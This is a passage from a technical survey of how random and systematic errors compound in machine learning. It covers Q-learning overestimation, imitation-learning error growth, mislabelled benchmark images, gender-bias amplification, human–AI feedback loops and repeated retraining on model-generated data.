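### How random errors become overestimates

GRPO judges finished answers. Many other reinforcement-learning methods, including those behind well-known game-playing systems, estimate the value of each possible action along the way. An action's value is the total reward that the learner can expect after taking it, with each later reward multiplied by a discount factor g, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. In Q-learning, the standard example, the learner takes an action, receives a reward r, looks at the actions available next, and updates its estimate towards

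r + g × (the highest estimated value among the next actions).

Picking the action with the highest estimated value introduces a bias, even when the errors in the estimates are random and average out to zero. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) considers n equally good actions, where the error in each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and e. The learner picks the highest estimate, which usually has a positive error.

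The size of the bias follows from a fact about random points. If n points fall at random on a line of length 1, they divide it into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the highest point lies on average at n/(n + 1). The errors cover a line of length 2e that starts at −e. The average highest error is therefore −e + 2en/(n + 1), which simplifies to e(n − 1)/(n + 1). The update multiplies it by the discount factor, so each one can add up to

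g e (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With e = 1, five actions and g = 0.99, the overestimate is 0.66. It carries back to the preceding step, where the learner adds to it by again picking the highest of several noisy estimates. If the actions are equally good at every step, the total bias approaches 0.66 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...), which is 66. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would give a true value of 100.

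This is the formula's upper limit. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2e, the learner always picks it and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be large in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and small in board games, where few moves are equally good.

An equal overestimate for every action would do no harm, because it would not change their ranking. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) notes that the real bias is uneven, and larger where the available actions have similar values. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 10, and another to a room with five actions worth 9.5 each. With e = 1, the second room appears to be worth 9.5 + 0.67 = 10.17 on average, so a learner will tend to prefer the worse door. Choosing the highest estimate turns random errors into a systematic preference for places with many similar options.

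Small errors can make learning fail on long tasks, because discounting leaves little difference between the values of neighbouring steps. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task with five actions at each step and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 60 steps away. They calculated that, in unfavourable conditions, learning should be expected to fail if the error bound e exceeds 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to steer round an obstacle to a goal. Learning failed completely when the discount factor g was 0.98. In one of the less successful set-ups, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

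Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that errors in value estimates can cause overestimation even when they are not random. If the estimates for several equally good actions are correct on average but not individually, the highest must be too high, whatever caused the errors. With five actions and a root-mean-square error of 1, it is too high by at least 0.5. They found large overestimates in a system that played Atari video games, even though this was a favourable setting for accurate estimates because the games contained no randomness. In some games, scores dropped when the overestimates began.

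### Separating choice from evaluation

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) proposed the usual remedy, which is to keep two sets of value estimates and train them on different experiences. One set is used to choose the action, and the other to estimate its value. A chance overestimate in the first set may still decide the choice, but the second set won't tend to share it. In the example of the doors, the second room's estimated value is then 9.5 on average, so the bias towards it disappears.

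Double Q-learning can also err in the opposite direction, by underestimating values. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9, and noise makes the first set of estimates choose the worse one 20% of the time. The second set then gives an average value of 9.8, below the best action's 10. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) also found that, in Thrun and Schwartz's model, double Q-learning with noisy estimates can have several approximate fixed points, so learning may settle on wrong values.

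The two sets also have to make different mistakes. To save computation, van Hasselt and colleagues used an older copy of the same network as the second set. This brought the estimates much closer to the truth and raised scores in several games, though they acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate the two roles. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement-learning algorithms.

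### When one mistake leads to the next

Errors can accumulate along a chain of actions even if there are no rewards and every label is right. In imitation learning, a learner trains on recordings of an expert, such as a driver, and each example pairs a situation with the expert's action. The recordings cover only situations the expert reached, so a learner that drifts towards the kerb may face a view that is not in them.

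Suppose the learner departs from the expert's choice in 0.1% of the situations that the expert would reach. If it could return to a familiar situation immediately after each mistake, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a task of 100 steps. In the worst case it never returns, and every step after the first mistake is also a mistake. A first mistake at step 10 then leads to 91 mistakes in total, and one at step 90 leads to 11. For an error rate p and a task of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most pT(T + 1)/2, a bound that grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The exact expected number is 4.9 for 100 steps and 18.8 for 200 steps, nearly four times as many.

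One way to avoid this growth is to let the learner act and have the expert say what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The training data then include the view from near the kerb. If the learner's error rate is 0.1% in those situations too, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200, so it grows only in proportion to length. The total harm may still be larger, because later corrections can't undo some mistakes, such as hitting the kerb.

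Theorists in a line of work that goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010 study imitation by reducing it to ordinary learning from labels. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) follows this approach and reaches a more favourable conclusion for learners that train only on recordings. The learner must choose the rule that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, and the expert must always act in the same way in the same situation. The paper limits how far the learner's complete runs can differ from the expert's. Suppose there are N candidate rules, including the expert's own, and n recorded runs. It follows from the paper's bound that, except with probability c, the share of the learner's runs that contain any departure from the expert is at most

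2 ln(N/c)/n.

The bound on the share of runs that contain a departure does not depend on the length of the task. With 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 recorded runs and c = 1%, that share is at most 0.23%. Even if the learner never recovers from a departure, the expected number of mistakes is at most 0.23 in 100 steps and 0.46 in 200. The bound stays the same because longer recordings contain more examples, so the error rate per step falls as the task gets longer. The worst-case count above used a fixed rate per step.

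This works only if the same rule applies throughout the task. If each of 100 steps needs its own rule, with 1,000 candidates for each, N is 1,000 to the power of 100, and the limit rises to 14% of runs. With 200 steps, the limit is 28%. Each departure in the longer task can also lead to mistakes on twice as many steps, so the worst-case number of mistakes again grows with the square of the task's length.

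Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, as in steering, because mistakes can grow in size as well as number. Suppose a learner's steering is off by 1 millimetre in the same direction at every step. If the vehicle removes a tenth of its accumulated deviation each step, the deviation levels off at about 10 millimetres. If the vehicle leaves the accumulated deviation unchanged, 100 steps produce a deviation of 100 millimetres. If it enlarges the deviation by a tenth each step, 100 steps produce about 138 metres.

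## Experiments with wrong labels in image recognition

Images are convenient for testing the theory of wrong labels because anyone can check a picture's label by looking at the picture. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "barbershop" and "suspension bridge". Researchers usually report a recogniser's accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs kept out of training.

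### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited the test sets of ten popular collections of images, text and sound. To narrow the search, they used a trained model's predictions to estimate how often labellers confuse each pair of classes, and flagged the examples where the model's probability for another class most exceeded its probability for the given label. Five paid workers then examined each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they examined a random sample of the flagged examples. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

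About half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the average error rate across the ten collections was at least 3.3%. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for the sketches of QuickDraw. It was 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet.

These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet's unflagged photographs, they found errors in 16%, and Northcutt and his co-authors raised their estimate for the validation set to nearly 20%. However, they count a photograph as an error if it shows two valid classes, even when its label is one of them. Without those photographs, the experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9%.

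In a newer audit of the whole validation set, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators draw a box around every object that stood out and name its class. They found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, a third of the photographs show more than one class, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Some are mistakes that many labellers would make. For example, one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, and non-experts can barely tell the two snakes apart. The annotators were not wildlife experts either. They also saw suggestions from models as they worked, so the new labels may share some of those models' mistakes.

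Wrong labels are even more common in collections of images chosen for their difficulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label, or 44% after correcting for the judges' mistakes. Half of its images come from ImageNet, and about a third of those are mislabelled, nearly three times the rate in the validation set. A recogniser that correctly identifies a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, so collecting photographs that recognisers fail on also collects mislabelled ones.

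### Which models reproduce the wrong labels

Northcutt and his co-authors tested 34 existing recognisers on the 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. The large network NASNet ranked first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The small network ResNet-18 went from last place to first. None of these photographs had been in the training data, so NASNet could not have memorised their labels. It had learned to predict labellers' mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes are systematic.

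The size of this reversal is less certain. The audit used the network ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet labels, and every replacement label came from its predictions. This selection favours networks similar to ResNet-50, including ResNet-18, a smaller version of it. But selection does not obviously explain a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the smaller VGG-11 beat VGG-19 on the corrected labels, since both belong to the family of networks used for flagging.

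Across the whole validation set, the ranking of the 34 models hardly changed after correction, because the 1,428 photographs make up only about 3% of the total. If such photographs made up 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues do not settle the cause. Larger networks may fit systematic errors more closely, or developers may have kept the designs that scored well on this test, including on its wrong labels.

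On the 2026 relabelling of ImageNet, accuracy rises by at most 1.2 points for conventionally trained recognisers, but by 5 to 6 points for chatbots that accept images. The recognisers may have learned ImageNet's mistakes while the chatbots did not. The difference could also arise because the annotators saw suggestions from such chatbots when they checked their work.

### Heavy random mislabelling

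Networks can tolerate far more wrong labels than these audits found if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled copies of pictures to a correctly labelled set. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised 91% of new MNIST digits. With ten, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85%. With five, the true class on ImageNet was among the network's five best guesses 70% of the time.

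A random label is sometimes correct. In the MNIST test, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit were correct, while each of the nine wrong answers appeared about 10 times. The network could learn from this small difference because the scattered mistakes largely cancelled out. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 50% for two classes, as in the earlier theory, and 90% for ten, just above the share of wrong labels in the MNIST test, which was about 89%.

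Random errors still increase the number of correct labels a network needs. With ten random labels per correct one, the MNIST network needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty it needed 10,000. Rolnick and colleagues added the random labels to an intact set of correct ones, whereas in a collection of fixed size each wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct examples harms learning more than adding wrong ones.

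Larger networks coped better with random labels, but in the ImageNet audit they reproduced more of the labellers' real mistakes. Both results would follow if larger networks are better at finding regularities in labels, because only systematic mistakes contain regularities.

### Random and systematic mislabelling at equal rates

The harm from a given rate of wrong labels depends on how much more common the right label is than the most common wrong one. Suppose that 40% of the labels in a ten-class collection are wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the other classes, the right label has 60% and each wrong one about 4%. If the mistakes for each class all name one similar class, the right label has 60% and the wrong one 40%. If those mistakes also all fall in a recognisable half of the pictures, the wrong label has 80% in that half and the right one only 20%.

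Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 20 randomly chosen labels for every correct one, and varied how strongly those labels favoured certain wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to what it was when the mistakes were spread evenly, until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes labelling mistakes that mostly fall in one related class as harder to handle than random ones, because the wrong labels are visually plausible. The MNIST results suggest a different reason. Mistakes that favoured easily confused digits did slightly less harm than mistakes that favoured arbitrary digits, so the damage probably comes from the correct label's narrower lead over the most common wrong label, whether or not the two classes look alike.

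In those tests, the chance of a wrong label depended on the class but not on the individual picture. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created wrong labels that depend on the visible properties of each picture. They degraded the pictures, for instance with blur, fog or low contrast, and had a group of classifiers label the results. A low-contrast photograph of a dog loses the detail of the fur and snout, and the silhouette that remains can be mistaken for a black cat.

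Islam and colleagues then tested two well-known methods for training on unreliable labels. In Co-Teaching, two networks train side by side, and each passes the other the examples it fits most easily. DivideMix uses a similar criterion to separate probably correct labels from suspect ones, and replaces the suspect ones with pseudo-labels. Both methods failed in ways that did not appear when unreliable classifiers had mislabelled a comparable share of the pictures. The researchers conclude that the structure of the mistakes matters as well as their rate.

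A likely explanation is that both methods treat an easily learned label as a sign that the label is right. This works for random mistakes, which a network usually fits late in training. But a network can learn a systematic mistake early, so both methods may accept the wrong label.

Medical images are a harder test because doctors often disagree about them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training methods on seven collections, including X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. Performance dropped substantially when many labels were wrong, and in collections whose mistakes came from real clinical labelling.

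For a controlled comparison, Ma and colleagues also generated artificial mistakes, which they call instance-dependent. A model trained on correct labels picks a plausible wrong label for each picture, but the procedure randomly sets each picture's chance of being mislabelled. Unlike the mistakes among the dogs in snow, these therefore do not cluster in any recognisable kind of picture, so the test probably understates the harm that systematic mistakes can do. The clinical collections may contain such clusters, but the researchers could not change the pattern of those mistakes while holding their rate constant.

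### Amplification when the labels are right

A model can enlarge a skew in its training data even if every label is correct. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known example, using imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people or things involved. In the training data, 33% of the people cooking were men and the rest were women. In the trained model's predictions for new pictures, 16% were men. The abstract's figures for the same result, 33% and 68%, are approximate gaps between the shares of women and men.

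Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification across 212 activities was 5 percentage points, and the skew grew in fewer than half of them. It tended to grow more for activities that were already heavily skewed. For example, in pictures of someone tuning an instrument or machine, the share of men rose from 88% to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the average amplification by 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by requiring the model's predictions for the whole test set to stay near the training proportions. This raised the share of cooks predicted to be male from 16% to 20%.

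### Disputes about the measurement

The comparison of 33% with 16% does not show which mistake the model made. It may have labelled male cooks as women, or labelled women in kitchens as cooking when they were not. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separated these two kinds of error using COCO, a second photograph collection that Zhao and colleagues had used. Of the keyboard pictures in COCO that show a man or a woman, 70% show a man, but when the model predicted a keyboard, it also predicted a man in 83% of cases. In pictures that did contain keyboards, the model labelled 78% of the people as men. In pictures of men, it predicted keyboards less often than it should have. The model's skew therefore came mainly from how it recognised gender.

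They also found that the original measure could link an object to the wrong gender. Men make up 56% of the people in COCO's oven pictures, so the measure counts ovens as male. But men make up 71% of the people in the whole collection, so they appear with ovens less often than that share would predict. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure therefore recorded a reduction in bias.

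Wang and Russakovsky's most serious finding is that almost all of the average amplification on COCO came from the model's general tendency to label people as men. It labelled the person a man in 75.6% of pictures, when the true share was 71.2%. After they adjusted the cut-off for that label to match the true share, measured amplification fell from 4 percentage points to 0.1.

The same explanation does not work for the large shifts on imSitu. A single badly placed cut-off would have moved predictions for cooking and tuning in the same direction, but those for cooking moved towards women and those for tuning towards men.

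Other researchers compare a model's skew with what random errors alone would produce. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes one such measure. A second program tries to guess people's gender from the model's outputs. It then tries again from the correct labels, after researchers have randomly altered enough of them to match the model's accuracy. Amplification is how much more often the program guesses correctly from the model's outputs than from the altered labels. This measure would miss a model that merely copies a skew, but it avoids counting ordinary inaccuracy as amplification.

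### What causes amplification

Classifiers amplify a skew partly because they choose the most likely answer, as the theory sections described. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves, for a simple family of problems, that even the most accurate possible classifier does this when the evidence in each example is weak compared with the difference in class frequency.

We can use the same kind of model to check whether this effect alone could explain the cooking result. If two-thirds of cooks are women, the best classifier would call 84% of them women only if the pictures revealed so little about gender that, with equal numbers of men and women, it would be right just 65% of the time. Most photographs of people probably reveal more than that, so the imSitu model probably added some amplification of its own.

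Controlled experiments have identified several conditions that affect how much networks amplify a link in their training data. Hall and colleagues randomly divided the classes of a standard image collection into two categories and turned some of the pictures into negatives, more often in one category than in the other. Whether a picture was a negative had nothing to do with what it showed, but it helped to predict the category. The networks consistently amplified this link when it was of intermediate strength, but did so little or not at all when it was absent or perfect.

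Small and large networks both amplified the skew more than those of medium capacity. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to recognise, here the negative, while a large one can use it alongside the picture's content to become more confident. The networks amplified the skew heavily early in training when negatives were easier to recognise than the category, but initially reduced it when negatives were harder to recognise. Accuracy was highest and amplification lowest at different values of a training setting that limits the size of a network's weights.

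The skew can also change after training. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines image generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step. On a collection of coloured digits, the same kind of generator reduced the skew in its training data when it used few steps and amplified it when it used many.

### From slightly biased people to a network and back

The skew in these studies came from the choice of pictures, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) began with a small error by the labellers and traced it through a network to new people. Fifty participants saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were truly more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their 5,000 answers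 gave that response for 65% of new sets.

To find out why the network enlarged the error, Glickman and Sharot trained it on other labels for the same faces.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Labels that read "more sad" | Network's answers that read "more sad" | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 50% | 51% | 96% |
| Correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 53% | 53% | 94% |
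| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% | 66% |
| Random labels with the same tilt | 50% | 53% | 100% | 50% |

In each of the last three rows, the labels tilt 3 points towards "sad", but the network's tilt ranges from 3 to 50 points because the labels contain different amounts of random error. When the labels follow the faces closely, the network can learn the task from the faces. When random errors obscure that link, the most common label becomes the best guess for more of the sets. When the labels are purely random, the network can learn only which label is most common, so it answers "more sad" every time.

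The network trained on the participants' answers was slightly more accurate than the participants (66% against 63%), even though its tilt was five times as large as theirs. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

In the next stage, new participants judged each set, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's response to that set, also took on much of the network's bias. The share of "more sad" among these answers rose from 50% before they interacted with the network to 61% by the last block of trials.

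A parallel experiment used people instead of the network. Participants who studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" for 55% of new sets, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. The people who saw those participants' answers showed no significant shift. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who worked with the network.

The network's stronger bias and its AI label both contributed to this difference. When Glickman and Sharot presented the network's answers as a person's, the share of participants' answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block to 55% in the last. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it rose from 49% to 55%. Each rise was about half as large as the one with the network labelled as an AI.

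A separate experiment compared random and systematic errors. Participants estimated what percentage of the moving dots on a screen were travelling to the right, and they worked with three simple programs. One was accurate, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors of the same average size. Working with the overestimating program raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and in a longer follow-up the bias was 5 points. The random errors caused no detectable shift, while the accurate program made people more accurate. Participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

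Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% showed White men. After viewing such pictures, participants were more likely to pick a White man as the probable financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

The size of the effect with the faces depends on how hard the task is. Participants saw each set for half a second and were right only 63% of the time, and the table shows that the same tilt stays small when labels are mostly accurate. The original error also shrank with practice, from 57% "more sad" answers in the first block to 52% in later blocks, so more experienced labellers would have given the network less error to amplify. Glickman and Sharot describe the process as a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment they did not train a second network on the new participants'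 answers. Those answers were less tilted than the first network's, so it is unclear whether another round would have increased or reduced the error.

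## Experiments with repeated retraining on a model's own output

The experiment with faces ended before a second network was trained on data from the new participants. Other researchers have run these later rounds, usually without people between one model and the next.

### Pseudo-labels within one training run

The shortest loop of this kind takes place within a single training run. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, kept only 500 of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures. After a short warm-up on the 500 labelled pictures, the network guessed labels for the rest and trained on its guesses, which it revised after each pass through the collection. The trained network was wrong on 52% of new pictures, compared with about 44% for a network trained on the 500 true labels alone, although small differences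 in the set-up make the comparison approximate. With 4,000 true labels, the same procedure lowered the error from about 19% to 11%.

Arazo and colleagues attribute the failure to confirmation bias, in which a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels. They also found that the network became much more certain about the images it misclassified during training. Discarding uncertain pseudo-labels therefore becomes less effective as training continues.

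The network trained on batches of 100 pictures, and with 500 true labels, only about one picture per batch had a true label. Arazo and colleagues set a minimum of 16 per batch by showing the same 500 pictures more often, which cut the error from 52% to 35%. They also tried mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and matching blends of their labels, making it less certain. With mixup, the minimum cut the error from 32% to 14%, but raising the minimum to 64 increased the error to 19%. With 4,000 true labels, each batch already contained eight or nine on average, so the minimum made little difference.

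The remedy worked less well for a network with about half as many weights, which still had an error of 30% with 500 labels because it fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the true ones. Randomly switching off 10% of its units during training reduced the error to 14%, but switching off 30% did not help. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also finds that confirmation bias is worse with fewer labels, and that better pseudo-labels early in training improve the final result.

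These experiments show little about how a skew between classes grows, because Arazo and colleagues knew the ten classes were equally common and penalised the network for putting too many pictures in one class.

### Datasets that grow with each round

Taori and Hashimoto measured such skews in three experiments based on their model of data feedback. In this setup, each round adds model-generated labels and fresh human (or otherwise correct) labels to the old data.

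The first experiment used artificial pictures in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, half of them of dogs. It began with 50,000 labelled pictures and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of pictures that the latest model called dogs grew by only 0.3 percentage points when models labelled half of the new pictures, and by 0.8 points when they labelled 80%. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 1.6 points respectively, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the larger dataset. The two runs also added 225,000 and 90,000 correct labels, so it is unclear how much the models' own labels contributed to the gains.

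The growth of the dataset also helped keep the skew small. When Taori and Hashimoto cut each round's training set back to 50,000 examples, the skew increased more.

The second experiment used imSitu, the dataset in which earlier researchers had found that a model exaggerated the share of women among cooks. Taori and Hashimoto selected activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the labelled people, and 70% overall. The first model, trained only on human labels, already answered "woman" for 90% of these pictures. After 16 rounds, the figure was 95% when models labelled half of the new pictures and 97% when they labelled 80%.

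Most of the increase therefore came before any feedback, but the later growth was not trivial. The share of people the model labelled as men fell from 10% to 5% in one case and 3% in the other. In activities where men were the majority, the share of "woman" answers dropped below 10%, although the true share was between 20% and 40%. The same models exaggerated both stereotypes, which a count of men and women across all activities could miss.

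### How the choice of words affects stability

In the third experiment, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences from the web. The training set began with 20,000 human completions, and each of 13 rounds added 4,000 by the model and 1,000 by people. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most likely candidates (here, those that together held 90% of the probability). Beam search develops several candidate texts in parallel (here, ten) and looks for the most probable one. For text, this is the equivalent of always choosing the most likely label.

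Repetitive completions often contained many quotation marks, so Taori and Hashimoto counted the marks. The last row of the table shows their remedy for beam search's instability.

| How the model produced text | Quotation marks per completion, first model | After 13 rounds | Five-word sequences that also occur in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Beam search | 2.5 | 5.7 | 11% |
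| Beam search with an overfitted model | about 0.6 | 0.8 | 25% |

Under beam search, the number of quotation marks exceeded the upper bound from the data-feedback theorem. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated the gap between a model and its training data from the first model alone, so the bound is reliable only if later models differ no more from their training data than the first one did.

Abusive language, by contrast, either held steady or declined. A separate classifier labelled 23% of the human text toxic, but only about 14.5% of the first models' completions. After 13 rounds, the figure was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. Feedback under beam search therefore moved the model further from the human figure here too, although most developers would welcome less toxic output.

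The remedy relies on the earlier finding that a network which fits all its training labels tends to reproduce their proportions. Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as many passes through the data, until it fitted the training text closely, and then used beam search as before. This removed most of the initial excess of quotation marks and slowed its growth. But perplexity on new text, which measures how badly a model predicts it, rose from 32 to 599. Nucleus sampling achieves similar stability without making predictions worse, so the result is more useful as support for the explanation than as a practical remedy.

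### X-rays and reports without fresh human data

Developers may not always have fresh human data to add. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined the extreme case, in which none is added. They trained an image generator on 5,534 real chest X-rays and had it produce the same number of artificial ones. They then trained each new generator only on the previous one's images. The share of X-rays showing men rose from 53% in the real set to 70% in the fourth generation.

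Chance can hardly explain this change. If each generator had reproduced the proportions in its training images, random sampling would typically have moved the male share by about 1.3 points over four generations. He and colleagues also ran a smaller test, in which one series of generators always trained on 500 images and another on a number that grew to 2,500. The male share reached 74% in both. Larger samples reduce random errors, so the equal results also suggest a systematic error.

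However, the shift toward male patients may be partly a measurement error. The paper names the program that detected diseases in the artificial images, but not the method that determined a patient's sex. The images became much less realistic with each generation, and a classifier that tends to label unclear images "male" would produce some of the same shift.

In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the X-rays real and replaced only the written reports. They trained each model on 9,781 real images paired with reports generated by its predecessor. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique, compared with 96% at the start. The share of reports that listed "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%. The real images offered little protection because the reports used as labels came from models. The reports were also generated with beam search,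 the method that was unstable in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment.

Some of the diagnostic figures should be read with caution because they appear to conflict. By one measure, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but by another, the share of all images in which the models found collapsed lungs rose from 34% to 95%. One possible reason is that a search for the term also counted reports that ruled the condition out.

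### Biographies and the link between gender and occupation

Unlike the X-ray study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) included a comparison model that kept training on human text. The researchers first trained a small language model from the Qwen family on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training. In some runs it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human-written biography, so about half of each text was still human. In others it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples.

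The training also took two forms. In one, every round restarted from the same early version of the model, so errors could pass from one round to the next only through the text. In the other, each round continued training the model from the previous round.

To measure bias, Proskurina and colleagues gave the model human biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a related one, such as "attorney" and "paralegal". For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into one average gap. All runs started with a gap of 13.2 points and a score of 42% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

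| Training after the first round | Highest later gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 | 35% |
| Continued openings, restarted model | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Whole biographies, restarted model | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |
| Continued openings, same model | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Whole biographies, same model | 18.8 | 13.5 | 25% |

The synthetic text probably caused the gap to grow, because the gap rose by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first synthetic round of all four runs and did not rise when the model was trained only on human text. The ranking of the four methods is less certain, because the gap often moved by several points between rounds. In the last row the gap nearly returned to its starting value, but by then the model was doing no better than guessing on general knowledge, so this does not show that the model recovered.

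Averages also hide large changes in individual professions. In the run with continued openings and the same model, the model recognised male attorneys 20 points more often than female ones at first, and 49 points more often at the end. It recognised male nurses less often than female nurses, and that gap grew from 9 points to 43. For interior designers, the gap shrank from 30 points to 21.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, since MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points while the gap was already rising. Their other indicator, perplexity, had improved by the end of all four synthetic runs, but they measured it on each round's own training text. It also improved in the run with only human biographies, so it was not a good test of the damage from synthetic text.

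### Movement towards a model's own level

A skew does not always grow. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, started with sets of 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's duties, at three levels of gender bias. Google's small model Gemma-2-2b-it wrote five new instructions from each one, then five from each of those, until the third generation contained 6,250. The model was not retrained between generations.

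One measure was the share of instructions whose numerical representation was much closer to typical examples of one gender, male or female, than to those of the other. This share rose from 8% to 11% in the set with the lowest initial bias, but fell from 18% to 13% and from 27% to 20% in the other two. Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the model has a natural level of about 11% to 13%. However, the set that began at 27% had moved a little less than halfway to that range.

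A second measure counted stereotypical pairings of pronouns and occupations. These rose from 20% to 34% in one set and from 47% to 58% in another, and stayed near 54% in the third. The three sets again moved closer together, but towards a much higher level. Bias can therefore grow as it approaches an equilibrium if the starting material is less biased than the model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a fixed model would behave this way. Suppose that 70% of the instructions it derives from a biased one are also biased, compared with 4% of those it derives from an unbiased one. If 27% of the instructions in the starting set are biased, the share falls to 16% in three generations. If 8% are biased, it rises to 11%. Both shares eventually reach 12%, because the influence of the starting set weakens with each generation while the model's two rates stay constant. Retraining can change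 those rates, which would also change the final share.

### Why the outcomes differ

Much of the difference between the experiments comes from how much change a model adds in a single round. In the CIFAR experiment this change was small, probably because most pictures clearly showed one class and the network closely fitted its training labels, so the frequency of dogs could decide only a few answers. In the imSitu experiment, the first model was already 20 points away from its data, so even a large supply of fresh human labels could not keep later models close to the human figure.

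The method used to generate outputs affects the size of this change. The comparison of nucleus sampling with beam search is the clearest evidence, since both used the same starting model and human data. The image generator's settings could also have contributed to the shift in the X-rays, because such settings can determine whether a generator reduces or amplifies a skew.

The proportion of human data also matters. In both of Taori and Hashimoto's image experiments, errors grew more when the model supplied more of the labels. But the X-ray and biography studies used different tasks, models and measures from those experiments, so we cannot attribute their larger shifts to the lack of fresh human data alone.

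The direction of change depends on how the starting material compares with what the model tends to produce. GPT-2 wrote less toxic text than people did, and beam search reduced the toxicity further. Gemma's toxicity rose from a low starting level and fell from a high one.

### Model collapse

Retraining can also destroy information without pushing a model in any particular direction. According to Proskurina and colleagues, Shumailov and co-authors (*Nature*, 2024) use the term "model collapse" for what happens when models train on earlier models' output, gradually drift away from the original data and lose rare events.

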